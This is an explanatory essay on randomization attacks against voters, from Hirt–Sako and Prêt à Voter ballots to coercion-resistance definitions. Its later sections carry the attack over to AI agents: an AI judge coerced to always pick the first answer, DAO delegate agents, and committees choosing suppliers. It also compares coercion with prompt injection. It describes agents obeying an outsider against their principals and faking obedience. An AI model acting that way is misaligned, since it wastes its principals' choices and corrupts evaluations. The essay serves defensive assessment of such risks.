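# Randomization attacks on voters and AI agents

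## What a randomization attack is

A randomization attack is a form of coercion against voters. The attacker orders a voter to fill in her ballot by a rule that has nothing to do with the candidates, then checks only that she followed it. The attack works even though he never learns whom she voted for. Her ballot is still counted, but it no longer expresses what she wanted. Cryptographers have known since 2000 that certain electronic voting systems are vulnerable to this attack. AI agents now also vote, grade and choose on behalf of people, which raises the question of whether someone could waste the agents' choices in the same way.

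Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol stand for election, and the ballot lists their names in a shuffled order that varies from paper to paper. The names are on the left half of the paper and the boxes are on the right. In the booth, the voter puts a cross beside her candidate, tears the paper down the middle and destroys the half with the names. An official scans the other half, and the voter takes a copy of it home. Anyone who looks at the copy can see which box she marked but can't tell whose name was next to it.

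Suppose an election has three candidates, listed in a random order on each ballot, so the first name may be Alice on one voter's ballot and Bob on her colleague's. Before polling day, the voter's employer tells her to put her cross in the first box, whatever name is beside it, and to bring the slip to work the next morning. If the cross is anywhere else, she loses her job. She can obey and still vote for her own candidate only if that candidate is listed first, which happens one time in three. The employer is a coercer, someone who uses threats or payment to make a voter act against her own wishes.

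Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2009) describe the attack similarly in *Improving and Simplifying a Variant of Prêt à Voter*. They call it a serious manipulation even though the resulting votes are random, because a coercer can run it on a large scale and check after the election who obeyed. They add that very few of the paper-based voting protocols proposed by then could withstand it.

Ballots like this, from a design called Prêt à Voter, have been used in a real election. *vVote* (Culnane, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Australian state of Victoria took 1,121 votes in November 2014 with a system derived from that design. Victorians rank the candidates, so a coercer there could demand that a voter write one, two, three and so on down the page. The designers say they did not intend the system to defend against randomization. Victoria's ordinary paper ballots already allowed the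 "Italian attack", in which a coercer assigns each voter a distinctive ranking and later looks for it among the published votes, and the designers saw no point in guarding against coercion that is harder to carry out and no more effective. That judgment is sensible for ballots with thirty names to rank, but it does not apply to the employer's case, where a ballot with one cross and three candidates leaves no room for a distinctive pattern.

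### Encrypted ballots and the public bulletin board

The voter takes a slip home so that she can check that her ballot reached the count. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) introduces newcomers to the cryptography that lets her do this without exposing her vote. The organisers of the election publish a key that anybody can use to encrypt a vote, and keep secret the matching private key needed to decrypt it. They can split the private key among several trustees so that no single official can open a ballot. The encryption also mixes a fresh random number into every ballot, so two ballots for the same candidate look different. Without the random number, an outsider could encrypt each candidate's name in turn and see which result matched a voter's ballot. A Prêt à Voter slip carries an encrypted copy of the candidate order. This copy and the position of the cross together make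 up the encrypted ballot, so no computer encrypts the vote itself.

The system then posts all the encrypted ballots on a bulletin board, a public log that accepts new entries but that nobody can secretly alter. A voter looks for her own ballot there. When voting ends, the authorities either shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots until nobody can trace them back to voters before decrypting them, or add up the encrypted votes and decrypt only the total. In both cases they publish a proof that the result matches the ballots on the board.

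A coercer can also read the board. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson point out in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* that ordinary schemes of this type therefore let him check up on voters. He encrypts a ballot for his candidate, tells the voter to post exactly that ballot, and looks for it on the board. The encryption doesn't hide the vote from him because he made the ciphertext himself.

### Receipt-freeness and coercion-resistance

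Such attacks led researchers to ask for more than a secret ballot. In voting security, a receipt is evidence that lets a voter prove to an outsider how she voted, but many voting systems also use the word for the paper a voter takes home. Ali and Murray (2016) recount in *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* that the cryptographer David Chaum reintroduced such papers in 2004 with their contents masked. A masked paper doesn't prove which candidate the voter chose, so it is easier to call the paper a slip and keep "receipt" for the proof.

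A voting system is receipt-free if a voter cannot prove to anyone how she voted, even if she wants to. According to Hirt and Sako (2000), she must neither obtain a receipt nor be able to construct one. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh et al., 2017) sets a stricter requirement that she be unable to prove her vote even if she works with the coercer and departs from the voting procedure to do so. This protects elections against bribes as well as threats. A voter can take the money, vote as she likes and lie about it, so a buyer has little reason to pay.

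Jonker, Mauw and Pang (2013), in *Privacy and Verifiability in Voting Systems*, credit Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra (1994) with the insight that secrecy cannot be optional. If a voter can reveal her vote, somebody can force her to, so the system has to make revealing it impossible. This proved difficult. According to Juels and colleagues, Hirt and Sako showed that Benaloh and Tuinstra's scheme was not receipt-free, and Tatsuaki Okamoto found the same fault in one of his own schemes, which he then repaired.

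The slip in the employer's case satisfies receipt-freeness because it gives no evidence about which candidate the voter chose. But it does show which box the voter marked, which is all the employer asked for.

Coercion-resistance, a stronger property, closes this gap. A system is coercion-resistant if a coercer cannot tell whether a voter obeyed him or voted as she wished. Ali and Murray explain that for receipt-freeness, the coercer only observes the election and uses whatever evidence a cooperating voter brings him. For coercion-resistance, he may also compose particular ballots for her to cast, or interact with her while she is voting. Every coercion-resistant system is therefore receipt-free, and every receipt-free system keeps the ballot secret, but neither statement holds in reverse.

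Juels and colleagues turn the idea into a game in which a coin toss decides what a targeted voter does. If the coin lands heads, she casts the vote she wants and gives the coercer a fake voting key. If it lands tails, she gives him her real key and doesn't vote. The coercer can see the bulletin board and post ballots of his own. After seeing the final tally, he guesses how the coin landed. Requiring that he do no better than chance would be too strict, because the tally alone can reveal a voter's choice. For example, if he knows that everyone else will vote Republican and one Democratic vote appears, he knows who cast it. The definition therefore compares his success with that of an imaginary coercer who learns only the totals. The scheme is coercion-resistant if the difference in their success is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*k* as the security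 parameter *k* (roughly, the length of the keys) grows.

A later definition fits the shuffled ballot more directly. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) uses a version in which a coerced voter can follow one of two strategies. The dummy strategy carries out the coercer's instructions blindly. The counter-strategy must achieve what the voter herself wants with very high probability, while the coercer's ability to tell the two strategies apart stays below a fixed bound, δ. Under the employer's order, the voter needs a way to go home with a cross in the first box and a vote for her own candidate. With a single ballot in a random order, she can do this only when her candidate is listed first, which happens one time in three, far less often than the definition requires.

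Bernhard and colleagues note that the cryptographers Tal Moran and Moni Naor define receipt-freeness strongly enough to cover forced randomization, so a claim that a system is "receipt-free" can be stronger or weaker depending on who makes it. Bernhard and colleagues also state that every definition of coercion-resistance assumes the voter has some time when the coercer is not watching. If he can monitor her for the whole voting period, no system will help her.

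### The origin of the attack and its two relatives

The Dutch cryptographer Berry Schoenmakers noticed the attack in 2000 and showed how it applied to a receipt-free election scheme that Hirt and Sako published that year. He seems to have shared the observation privately, since later authors cite it as a personal communication. The name was in use before the 2005 paper that usually gets the credit. An early version of that paper by Juels and Jakobsson alone, which the Cryptology ePrint Archive (a public repository of cryptographic papers) received in November 2002, has a paragraph headed "Randomization attack".

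The 2005 paper discusses randomization alongside forced abstention and the simulation attack, and argues that receipt-freeness alone protects voters against none of them. The attacks differ in what the coercer demands and what he must see to enforce it.

In a randomization attack, a coercer demands that a voter submit randomly composed ballot material. To enforce this, he must be able to see the form of her ballot, for example on her slip or on the bulletin board. He does not learn which candidate received the vote, and Juels and colleagues note that the voter may not know either. The attack nullifies her own choice with high probability.

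Forced abstention is simpler. The coercer demands that the voter stay away, and he only needs to see who has voted. Most receipt-free schemes of the time made that easy because they publicly identified each voter to show that she was entitled to take part. Okamoto's repaired scheme appeared to be an exception because the authority checked enrolment privately, but the public then could not verify that everyone who voted was on the roll.

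In a simulation attack, the coercer demands the voter's private key after she has registered and before the election opens, then votes in her place. To do this, he needs to know whether the key is genuine. Juels and colleagues examined schemes in which he can check, for instance by testing the key against a value the authorities had published. Their own remedy uses fake keys that he cannot distinguish from real ones.

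A coercer can also combine these attacks. Where voters may write in a name, he can give each of them a different meaningless string of characters to write instead. If the authorities publish the write-in votes, he can look for his strings and see who obeyed. The strings match no real candidate, so those votes are lost.

Keeler and Smyth describe the attack as an order to choose by a randomizing method such as tossing a coin. The coercer can't check a coin toss made in a voting booth, so a voter can ignore that order without risk. The coercer can enforce an order that leaves a visible mark, and such an order need not be random itself. "Always mark the first box" is a fixed rule, but it produces a random vote because the names on the ballot are shuffled. In *Buying random votes is as hard as buying no-votes*, Popoveniuc and Stanton (2008) write that an order to mark a fixed position is a meaningful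 attack if voters can take their slips away or if the system posts the ballots on a bulletin board.

Randomizing votes can help an attacker when most of the people he coerces would otherwise have voted for his opponent. In the 2005 paper's example, a supporter of the Republican party in a United States election attacks voters in a heavily Democratic district. Once these voters mark boxes by rule, their votes spread evenly over the candidates, and the Democratic lead in the district shrinks. The attacker can choose the district by its voting record, without knowing how any individual leans. The same attack in a Republican stronghold would hurt his own party.

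### From voters to AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks and makes choices with some independence. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent might cast a shareholder's votes, grade answers from students or other AI models, or decide which supplier gets a contract. For agents, the term "coercer" also covers anyone who uses threats or payment to make an agent act against its principal's wishes.

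Such an agent could be open to the same attack. Suppose a grader reads two answers and reports which is better. To keep the grading fair, the software around it shuffles the answers, labels them A and B, and publishes only the letter the grader picks. An outsider who can make the grader pick A every time needs only the published letters to see that it is complying. He does not know which answer wins in any round, and the grades reflect the shuffle instead of the quality of the work. Demanding that a particular answer win would be a different, more familiar kind of manipulation, and he could not check it from the letters alone.

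There appears to be no documented case of a randomization attack on an AI agent, and no study devoted to one, so the grader example is inferred from voting theory. The inference is fairly safe about what an outsider can learn from a published letter, because that depends on the shuffle and the log, whether a person or a program made the choice. It is less certain about pressure, because a voter obeys her employer for fear of losing her job, and voting theory doesn't establish that a threat or a bribe would influence a program.

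## Why a receipt-free vote can still be randomized

The election scheme to which Schoenmakers first applied the attack closely resembles the grader with its shuffled answers. *Efficient Receipt-Free Voting Based on Homomorphic Encryption* (Hirt and Sako, 2000) presented the scheme as the first practical receipt-free one. Voters who use it cannot prove how they voted, but a coercer can still make them vote at random.

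### How the Hirt–Sako scheme works

A voter who encrypts her own vote can easily make a receipt. She picks the random number used in the encryption, and if she reveals it, anyone can repeat the encryption and confirm her vote. Hirt and Sako found a less obvious leak in Benaloh and Tuinstra's scheme, where the voter arranges a series of encrypted vote pairs in random order. She can choose a phrase and derive the order from it with a public hash function, which turns any text into a fixed string of random-looking bits. The phrase then works as a receipt, because she could hardly have found a phrase to match an order she had already chosen.

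Hirt and Sako therefore leave the random choices to the authorities who run the election. The authorities prepare an encrypted vote for each candidate, and the voter only points to the one she wants.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are the candidates and there are three authorities. The authorities start from a public list of three encrypted votes, one per candidate, encrypted with the random number fixed at zero so that everyone can tell which is which. The first authority re-encrypts each vote, which changes the ciphertext but not the vote inside, and reorders the list. The second authority does the same to the first one's list, and the third to the second's. Each posts its list on the bulletin board with a proof that it shuffled honestly and did not add an invalid vote. The proof does not reveal the new order.

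Each authority also tells the voter privately how it reordered the list. This requires an "untappable" channel, which a coercer cannot listen in on even if he is standing next to her. The voter can write down what she receives but cannot prove to anyone that she received it. Hirt and Sako think that receipt-freeness probably always needs a physical assumption of this kind.

Every voter gets her own list, so the order differs from voter to voter. One voter's list might develop like this:

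| Stage | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public starting list | Alice | Bob | Carol |
| After the first authority | Carol | Alice | Bob |
| After the second authority | Alice | Carol | Bob |
| After the third authority | Bob | Carol | Alice |

After the first shuffle, the public sees only three unreadable ciphertexts at each stage. But the authorities have told the voter that the first authority moved position 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, the second swapped positions 1 and 2, and the third swapped positions 1 and 3. She can therefore follow Alice through the shuffles to position 3. To vote for Alice, she publicly announces "3" and has nothing more to do in the election.

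The authorities then add up the encrypted votes that the voters pointed to and decrypt only the sum. They can still recover each candidate's total if they give each candidate a suitable value. With 1,000 voters, for example, a vote for Alice can count as 1, a vote for Bob as 1,000 and a vote for Carol as 1,000,000. A sum of 233,355,412 means 412 votes for Alice, 355 for Bob and 233 for Carol.

### Designated-verifier proofs

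A dishonest authority could lie to the voter about the order and so send her vote to the wrong candidate. She therefore needs proof that each authority told her the truth. An ordinary proof would also convince a coercer she showed it to, which would make it a receipt. Hirt and Sako instead use a designated-verifier proof, which convinces only one chosen party. Markus Jakobsson, Sako and Russell Impagliazzo introduced the technique in 1996.

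The authority in effect proves that either one ciphertext is a re-encryption of another or the maker of the proof knows the voter's secret key. The voter knows she has kept her key to herself and didn't make the proof, so she can conclude the re-encryption is genuine. The proof doesn't convince a coercer, because the voter could have made it herself.

The voter can forge because the authority uses a commitment that only she can open in more than one way. Her secret key is *z* and her public key is *h* = *g*ᶻ, where *g* is a public element of a group of prime order *q*. The authority commits to two numbers, *w* and *r*, by sending *s* = *g*ʷ*h*ʳ, which equals *g*ʷ⁺ᶻʳ. The authority cannot find a second pair that gives the same *s* without knowing *z*, but the voter can pick any new *w*′ and solve *w*′ + *zr*′ = *w* + *zr* for *r*′, working modulo *q*. For example, if *q* = 11, *z* = 3, *w*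 = 2 and *r* = 4, then *w* + *zr* = 14. She could claim instead that *w* was 5 and *r* was 3, which also gives 14.

The rest of the proof depends on *w* staying fixed. The authority re-encrypted the vote with a secret number ξ and shows that it knows ξ by answering a random challenge *c* with *u* = *d* + ξ(*c* + *w*), where *d* is another number it committed to beforehand. If *w* cannot change once the challenge arrives, only someone who knows ξ can reliably answer correctly. But the voter can change *w* after seeing *c*, so she can make *c* + *w* equal any value she planned for. She can therefore produce a valid-looking proof for any two ciphertexts, even if they contain different votes.

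This lets her deceive a coercer who names a candidate. Suppose he told her to vote for Carol, but she voted for Alice by announcing position 3. She tells him that the third authority swapped positions 2 and 3, which would have put Carol third, and forges a matching proof. She needs to lie about only one authority, as long as that authority is not working with him. If she doesn't know which authorities are honest, she has to guess, and her risk of being caught rises with the number he has corrupted.

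The voter also has to know her own secret key. If she could show that she didn't know it, the coercer would realise that she could not have forged the authorities' proofs, and the proofs would then serve as receipts.

### What happens under the order "announce position 1"

Now suppose the coercer names a position instead of a candidate, telling the voter to announce position 1, whatever is there. On her list, position 1 holds the vote for Bob. She announces "1", the board records it beside her name, and Bob gets a vote from an Alice supporter. The coercer sees that she obeyed. He does not know that Bob got her vote, and does not need to. Other voters given the same order may find Carol or Alice in position 1.

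The scheme protects a voter by letting her lie about how the authorities shuffled her list, but this coercer never asks about the shuffle. After the authorities finish, she adds only a number from 1 to 3 to the public record, and the coercer has already told her which number to use.

A false complaint could let the voter follow the coercer's instruction and still choose her candidate, but he can prevent this by also forbidding complaints, which he can see. If an authority's proof fails, she may complain publicly, and the election then ignores that authority's shuffle. The rules limit the number of complaints, but nobody can check whether a complaint is honest, since she cannot prove what came through the private channel. In the example, she could complain about the third authority. The list would return to the second authority's order, with Alice first, so she could announce "1" and still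 vote for Alice.

Hirt and Sako concede in one sentence of their security analysis that a coercer can still force a voter to abstain or to vote randomly. They thank Schoenmakers, among others, for discussions, so the concession may be partly due to him.

### How random the vote is, and how easily the coercer catches defiance

Suppose there are *L* options and, from the coercer's point of view, the hidden order is equally likely to be any of the *L*! possible ones. One honest authority can ensure this, whatever the other authorities do, if it shuffles uniformly at random and keeps the result from the coercer.

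A given candidate comes first in (*L* − 1)! of the *L*! orders, so the chance of being first is 1/*L*. With three candidates there are six orders, and each candidate comes first in two of them. A voter who obeys is therefore equally likely to vote for any candidate. The coercer learns nothing about which candidate got the vote, because "1" appears beside the voter's name whichever it was.

The same symmetry makes the scheme receipt-free. When a voter chooses freely, her candidate is equally likely to be in any position, so the position she announces is no evidence of her choice. But if a coercer dictates the position, her vote goes to a random candidate. A designer can't prevent this by making the shuffle less even. If Alice came first on 60% of the lists, an order to announce "1" would produce fewer random votes, but every freely chosen "1" on the board would be evidence of a vote for Alice.

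A voter who disobeys the order and votes for her own candidate passes the check only if that candidate happens to be in position 1, which has probability 1/*L*. If she does this on *n* ballots with independently shuffled lists, she passes every check with probability *L*⁻ⁿ. With three candidates and ten ballots, this is 1 in 59,049. With two options and 20 ballots, it is 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 ballots could come from separate elections or from many contests on one day.

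For elections with two options, Hirt and Sako give a faster version of the scheme. The authorities pass along a single encrypted vote, and each secretly flips it to the opposite vote or leaves it alone. The voter then announces whether to count the final ciphertext as it stands or flipped. If a coercer orders her always to say "as it stands" and she obeys, her vote is equally likely to go to either option.

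One ballot is a weak test because, with two options, half of the voters who disobey still pass it. If a voter obeys on 19 ballots and votes freely only in the contest she cares about most, she still has an even chance of escaping notice. But the coercer never accuses an obedient voter by mistake, because anyone who followed the order has the right number beside her name. This makes his threat easier to believe, since a frightened voter knows that obeying will keep her safe.

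Free voters announce each position about equally often, so election officials might notice the attack if unusually many voters announced the same position. A coercer can avoid this by assigning different positions to different voters. The totals on the board then look normal, and he can still check each voter against his own list.

### What the attack needs

Receipt-freeness hides the option a voter chose, but the attack needs only her visible action, the part of the choice that the coercer can observe. A hidden mapping links that action to an option. In the Hirt–Sako scheme, the visible action is the announced position and the hidden mapping is the shuffled order. A coercer can randomize votes whenever he can see the action, he can name an action that is valid on every ballot, and the voter cannot rearrange the mapping to suit herself.

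Other people's votes can hide a voter's disobedience when a coercer names a candidate, but not when he names a position on the ballot. Heather and Schneider, in *A Formal Framework for Modelling Coercion Resistance and Receipt Freeness*, describe a voter, Zara, whose coercer tells her to vote for Alice. Zara votes for Bob, but another voter, Juan, votes for Alice without the coercer's knowledge. The coercer finds the Alice vote he expects in the result and can't tell that it isn't Zara's. Juan's vote wouldn't help Zara if she had been told to choose a position, because the coercer would check the number beside her name, which nobody else's vote changes.

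### The same weakness in Prêt à Voter

Prêt à Voter gets the same result with paper. The printed order of the candidates is the hidden mapping, and the position of the cross is the visible action. The voter reads the order in the booth, so she doesn't need three private messages and a set of proofs. Like a Hirt–Sako voter, she can't change the order.

A coercer who demands a mark in a fixed place, as Küsters and colleagues describe, therefore randomizes votes here too. The 1/*L* calculation still applies if every order of the candidates is equally likely. If the printer only rotates a fixed list, so that Alice, Bob, Carol can become Bob, Carol, Alice but never Bob, Alice, Carol, each candidate still comes first on a third of the ballots, so the vote of someone who obeys is just as random.

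A randomization attack doesn't require a flaw in the cryptography. In *Proving Prêt à Voter Receipt Free Using Computational Security Models*, Khader, Ryan and Tang proved a variant of Prêt à Voter receipt-free by showing that anyone who broke that property could also break the underlying encryption scheme. They add that informal analyses suggest Prêt à Voter itself is receipt-free under certain assumptions. Heather and Schneider still use Prêt à Voter as their example of a system open to randomization, with a coercer who insists on a cross in the top box. The two findings are compatible because this coercer doesn't need to break the encryption or learn the vote.

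Küsters and colleagues designed a version that resists the attack in a way that supports this diagnosis. Each candidate's name is on a separate piece of paper with its own box. The voter marks one piece, tears off all the names and shuffles what is left before she leaves the booth. An order to mark the first piece is then useless, because she decides which piece comes first.

A hidden vote can fail to protect voters in other ways. *Not-So Hidden Information*, by Clark, Hengartner and Larson, shows that in Punchscan, another paper system, a coercer can use instructions about the slip to tilt votes towards a candidate he prefers.

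### Write-in votes

Write-in votes make a coercer's check even easier. In the variant that Juels and colleagues describe, he tells each voter to write in a meaningless string, which both proves that she obeyed and wastes her vote.

The string is a much stronger test than a position on a short list. A voter who disobeys passes the position check one time in *L*, which is often enough to be worth the risk when *L* is two or three. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters, so the chance that somebody else writes hers by accident is negligible, and the coercer can be almost certain after a single ballot whether she obeyed. Shuffling the ballots thoroughly before opening them doesn't help, because he doesn't need to know which one was hers.

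Hirt and Sako also argue that any receipt-free scheme must restrict voters to a fixed set of valid votes, because a voter who can submit free text can tag her ballot. For instance, she might agree with a vote buyer on an odd spelling of his candidate's name, which he could then look for in the results. Her vote would still count for that candidate, whereas a meaningless string would waste it.

Write-ins therefore fail for a different reason from the Hirt–Sako scheme. A voter who writes a recognisable string can prove what she wrote, so the election is not receipt-free, whereas announcing position 1 in the Hirt–Sako scheme proves nothing about her candidate. Juels and colleagues leave write-ins out of their model because they undermine coercion-resistance whenever an observer can see the complete tally with the write-in votes. Authorities could close this channel by publishing only the number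 of write-ins that matched no candidate, but the public would then have to trust them about what those ballots contained.

### Is the definition of receipt-freeness too narrow?

A critic could object that the Hirt–Sako scheme was never properly receipt-free, because a good definition would require a scheme to protect a voter's freedom to choose as well as the secrecy of her choice. On this view, the supposed gap between being receipt-free and resisting randomization comes from defining the term poorly.

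Researchers disagree about what receipt-freeness means. Heather and Schneider sort the definitions by the orders a coercer may give. Under Okamoto's definition, he may name a candidate but may not say how the voter should cast the vote. Under Benaloh and Tuinstra's, he may also dictate how she votes for that candidate. Neither covers the order "announce position 1", because it doesn't name a candidate. Definitions of coercion-resistance don't necessarily cover it either. Heather and Schneider examine one by Stéphanie Delaune, Steve Kremer and Mark Ryan, in which the coercer apparently also has to name a candidate every time. Only Heather and Schneider's own strongest definition, which allows any instruction the voter is able to follow, covers randomization.

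The timing of the coercer's instructions also matters. Fraser, Quaglia and Smyth analysed three definitions in *A critique of game-based definitions of receipt-freeness for voting* and found that each assumes a different kind of attacker. In one of them, by Aggelos Kiayias and colleagues, the coercer cannot give instructions before the vote and only examines the evidence afterwards. A randomization attack starts with an instruction, so this definition cannot represent it.

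Fraser and colleagues use DEMOS, a voting system that satisfies such a definition, to show what the definition can miss. A DEMOS voter receives a card with a code beside each candidate's name and votes by entering a code. If a coercer asks for the card after the election, she can swap the codes and claim that the one she entered belonged to his candidate. If he sees the card before telling her whom to vote for, she can no longer swap them. Fraser and colleagues regard it as an open problem whether receipt-freeness should cover this case or leave it to coercion-resistance.

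Küsters and Truderung (2009), in *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols*, give a good reason not to limit the coercer's orders in advance. His aims are hard to predict. He may be using the present election only to find out who obeys, so that he knows whom to coerce at a later one. An order to announce position 1 would serve that purpose well.

*Receipt-Free Universally-Verifiable Voting with Everlasting Privacy* (Moran and Naor, 2006) gives the critic the best support, with a definition of receipt-freeness strong enough to cover forced randomization. The definition compares a real election with an ideal one. In the ideal election, each voter gives her vote to a trusted party who announces only the result, and a coercer can only make her abstain. In the real election, he can question her and give her any commands, and she answers according to a prepared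 strategy for faking obedience. The real election is receipt-free if a coercer in the ideal one could produce a convincing imitation of everything the real coercer sees.

The Hirt–Sako scheme does not meet this standard because the voter has no strategy that reliably both looks obedient and casts the vote she wants. If she obeys the order to announce position 1, a random vote is counted instead of her own, which a coercer in the ideal election could not cause. If she votes as she wishes in a three-candidate election, the coercer can see from the board that she disobeyed two times in three.

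Moran and Naor also built a scheme to meet their definition, so the standard can be met. The voter uses a machine that prints a slip listing every candidate alphabetically, with random words beside each name. She types the words for the candidates she rejects, the machine prints a coded commitment behind a shield, and then she types the words for her chosen candidate. The slip doesn't show the order in which she typed the words, so even if a coercer dictates all of them, she can still type them in the order that votes for the candidate she wants.

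So the critic is right that receipt-freeness can have a stronger meaning, and it is the usual definition that fails to rule out randomization. But a coercer can still randomize votes in the Hirt–Sako scheme, whichever definition is used.

Even under Moran and Naor's definition, the coercer keeps one power, forcing a voter to abstain, because he can do that in the ideal election too. Juels and colleagues' definition of coercion-resistance rules out forced abstention as well, but a system can satisfy it only if voters can cast their ballots anonymously.

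## How to tell whether a system of AI agents is exposed

The conditions that expose a ballot to randomization also give an assessor most of what she needs to examine a system of AI agents. She also has to ask whether a threat or a payment could work on a program at all. The following check is an inference from voting theory, and nobody appears to have tried it on a working system. It asks five questions in order:

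1. Can an outsider reach the agent, or the person who operates it, with a threat or a payment?
2. Which part of the agent's choice can the outsider see?
3. Is the rule he demands unrelated to the merits of the options?
4. Can the agent look obedient and still choose freely?
5. Can the outsider reward or punish the agent or its operator afterwards?

Reach and visibility come first because an assessor who finds either of them missing can usually stop there.

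An outsider can reach an agent through anything it reads, such as a message, a web page or an answer it has to grade. The outsider can also reach the agent's operator, who can rewrite its instructions. Voting theory applies almost unchanged to the operator, who can fear losing a job or money just as a voter can.

The visible part of a choice includes everything that leaves the system. If a judge publishes a letter and a paragraph of reasons, a coercer can check both, and the paragraph can contain an agreed phrase, as a write-in vote can. If the coercer can also see which option the letter stands for, he can demand a particular winner, which is a more serious problem than randomization.

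Whether a rule is unrelated to the merits of the options depends on the system as well as the rule's wording. If the system lists options in the order people submitted them instead of shuffling them, "pick the first option" favours whoever submits early.

An agent can fake obedience if it can rearrange the hidden mapping, replace its choice later without the coercer noticing, or produce a false record that the coercer cannot tell from a real one. If it can do none of these, the coercer's check works, but he still needs a way to act on the result, such as a payment or control over the operator's contract. If he has no such way, the risk is lower but not gone, because an agent might give in to a threat that nobody could carry out if it believes it.

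### Coercion, prompt injection and compromised agents

In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in text that an agent reads, and the agent mistakes them for instructions from its principal. A coerced agent can know that an order comes from an outsider and goes against its principal's wishes, but it obeys because of what the outsider threatens or offers.

Coercion and injection can arrive through the same document, so an evaluator cannot distinguish them by channel. The evaluator can instead remove the threat and keep the instruction. If the agent still complies, the threat was unnecessary and the case looks like injection. Hiding an agent's choices weakens coercion because the coercer can no longer tell whether to punish. It does not help against injection, because an injected agent follows its instructions whether or not anyone is watching.

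An attacker who has compromised an agent holds its keys or controls the computer it runs on, so he can make the choice himself without threatening or deceiving the agent, much as the coercer in a simulation attack votes with a stolen key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) likewise lists prompt injection and key compromise as separate risks for agents that make transactions.

### An AI judge that compares shuffled answers

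The grader discussed earlier compares two shuffled answers and publishes only a letter. An outsider could tell it to always pick A, the answer it sees first.

For example, an attacker might tell an AI judge to always answer A when it compares two contestants' entries, labeled A and B in shuffled order. He can probably reach the judge, because the contestants write the text it reads. He can see its answers, and a fair shuffle makes his rule unrelated to quality. The judge can't change the order and gives only one letter, so it can't both obey him and choose freely. If it defies him, it will soon publish a B. The system is exposed if he can reward or punish the judge's answers, for instance by paying the operator or withdrawing business from her.

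Real judges complicate his check a little, because many favour one position even without any pressure. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. The study presented each pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that position A won. On MT-Bench, a standard set of comparisons, the bias ran from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were not uniformly better, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.004 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scoring 0.083.

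Suppose an uncoerced judge picks A in 69% of comparisons, a bias of 0.19. It would pick A ten times in a row about 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for an unbiased judge. The coercer therefore needs a few more rounds before he can trust a run of A's.

If the owner checks her judge by running the same comparisons again, a judge that always picks A will look reliable because it gives the same verdict every time. Norman and colleagues point out that such a judge would have perfect repeatability but the largest possible position bias, 0.5. They found milder cases in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both scored above 0.95 for repeatability but had position biases of 0.192 and 0.125.

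An auditor can test whether a judge is following a rule to always pick A by showing it the same two answers in both orders. A judge following the rule picks A both times, while an honest judge that prefers the same answer in both orders picks A once and B once. But honest judges often fail this test too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) applied it to 1,120 pairs of answers and found that verdicts failed to reverse in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. The auditor therefore has to compare a judge's failure rate with its normal rate, and even a rate of 100% would not show whether a threat, an injected instruction or a fault was responsible.

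As in an election, a coercer could keep the totals normal by varying his orders, in this case the letter the judge must pick in each round. Swapping the answers would still expose the judge if it also followed the coercer's list during the audit, because its letter would stay the same when the answers changed places.

### Agents that vote for token holders

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, keeps its rules and often its money in programs on a blockchain, a ledger maintained by many computers. Its members vote on proposals, such as a change in fees. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common arrangement as a yes-or-no vote in which each token counts as one vote. When the vote is on the blockchain, token holders can delegate their voting rights to another address. An AI agent could control that address and vote on behalf of everyone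 who delegated to it.

An AI agent that votes as a delegate in a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is easy to watch. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger et al., 2026) describes DAOs as organizations in which all governance information is public and members use pseudonyms. A coercer may not know who operates a delegate, but he can see how its address voted. If the agent reads the open forums where members discuss proposals, he can also reach it there. Pseudonyms do not prevent payment either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) notes that cryptocurrencies let people open accounts and transfer funds without identifying themselves, under payment rules that a program can enforce. A program could therefore pay a bribe only if the public record shows the vote the briber wanted.

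Unlike in the judge's case, nobody has shuffled the options here, so a "yes" means the same thing on every ballot. An order always to vote yes would therefore favour whoever writes the proposals instead of randomizing the results. To randomize the votes, the coercer has to build randomness into the order. For example, he could tell the agent to vote yes if a public random number, drawn after the proposal appears, is even, and no if it is odd. He could then check the recorded vote against the number, so the agent could not hide disobedience.

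A DAO that publishes every delegate's vote is exposed both to randomization and to a coercer who demands a particular vote. An assessor should report the exposure to direct coercion as the larger weakness. Coercing even one agent can do a lot of harm, because a delegate that obeys wastes the votes of all the token holders it represents.

According to Balietti and colleagues, DAOs can also vote on platforms such as Snapshot, which handle the voting centrally and put only the final result on the blockchain. This helps against coercion only if the platform also hides individual votes, so an assessor has to check what it displays and to whom.

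### A committee whose votes stay private

Suppose a company has seven agents vote on which supplier gets a contract. Each agent sees the suppliers in its own shuffled order, and the company announces only the winner. An outsider tells one agent to vote for the first supplier on its list and threatens to have it replaced if it refuses.

The attacker may be able to reach the agent and may have enough influence to carry out his threat, but he can't see its vote or its list. He also can't infer them from the result, because six other votes helped decide the winner, which could be anywhere on the agent's list. The agent can therefore ignore him and claim that it obeyed. This committee fails the visibility test, so no further checks are needed.

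This protection depends on what "private" covers. If the company publishes the count and the vote was 7 to 0, everyone knows how each agent voted, although the shuffled lists still hide where the winning supplier appeared on each agent's list. If the company publishes the agents' reasons, those could include a marker or mention the list order. An agent that can send email could also forward its records to the outsider. A shared list would give the outsider a weaker check. If all seven agents saw the suppliers in the same order and he later learned it, he would know that some had disobeyed whenever the first supplier lost, though not which ones.

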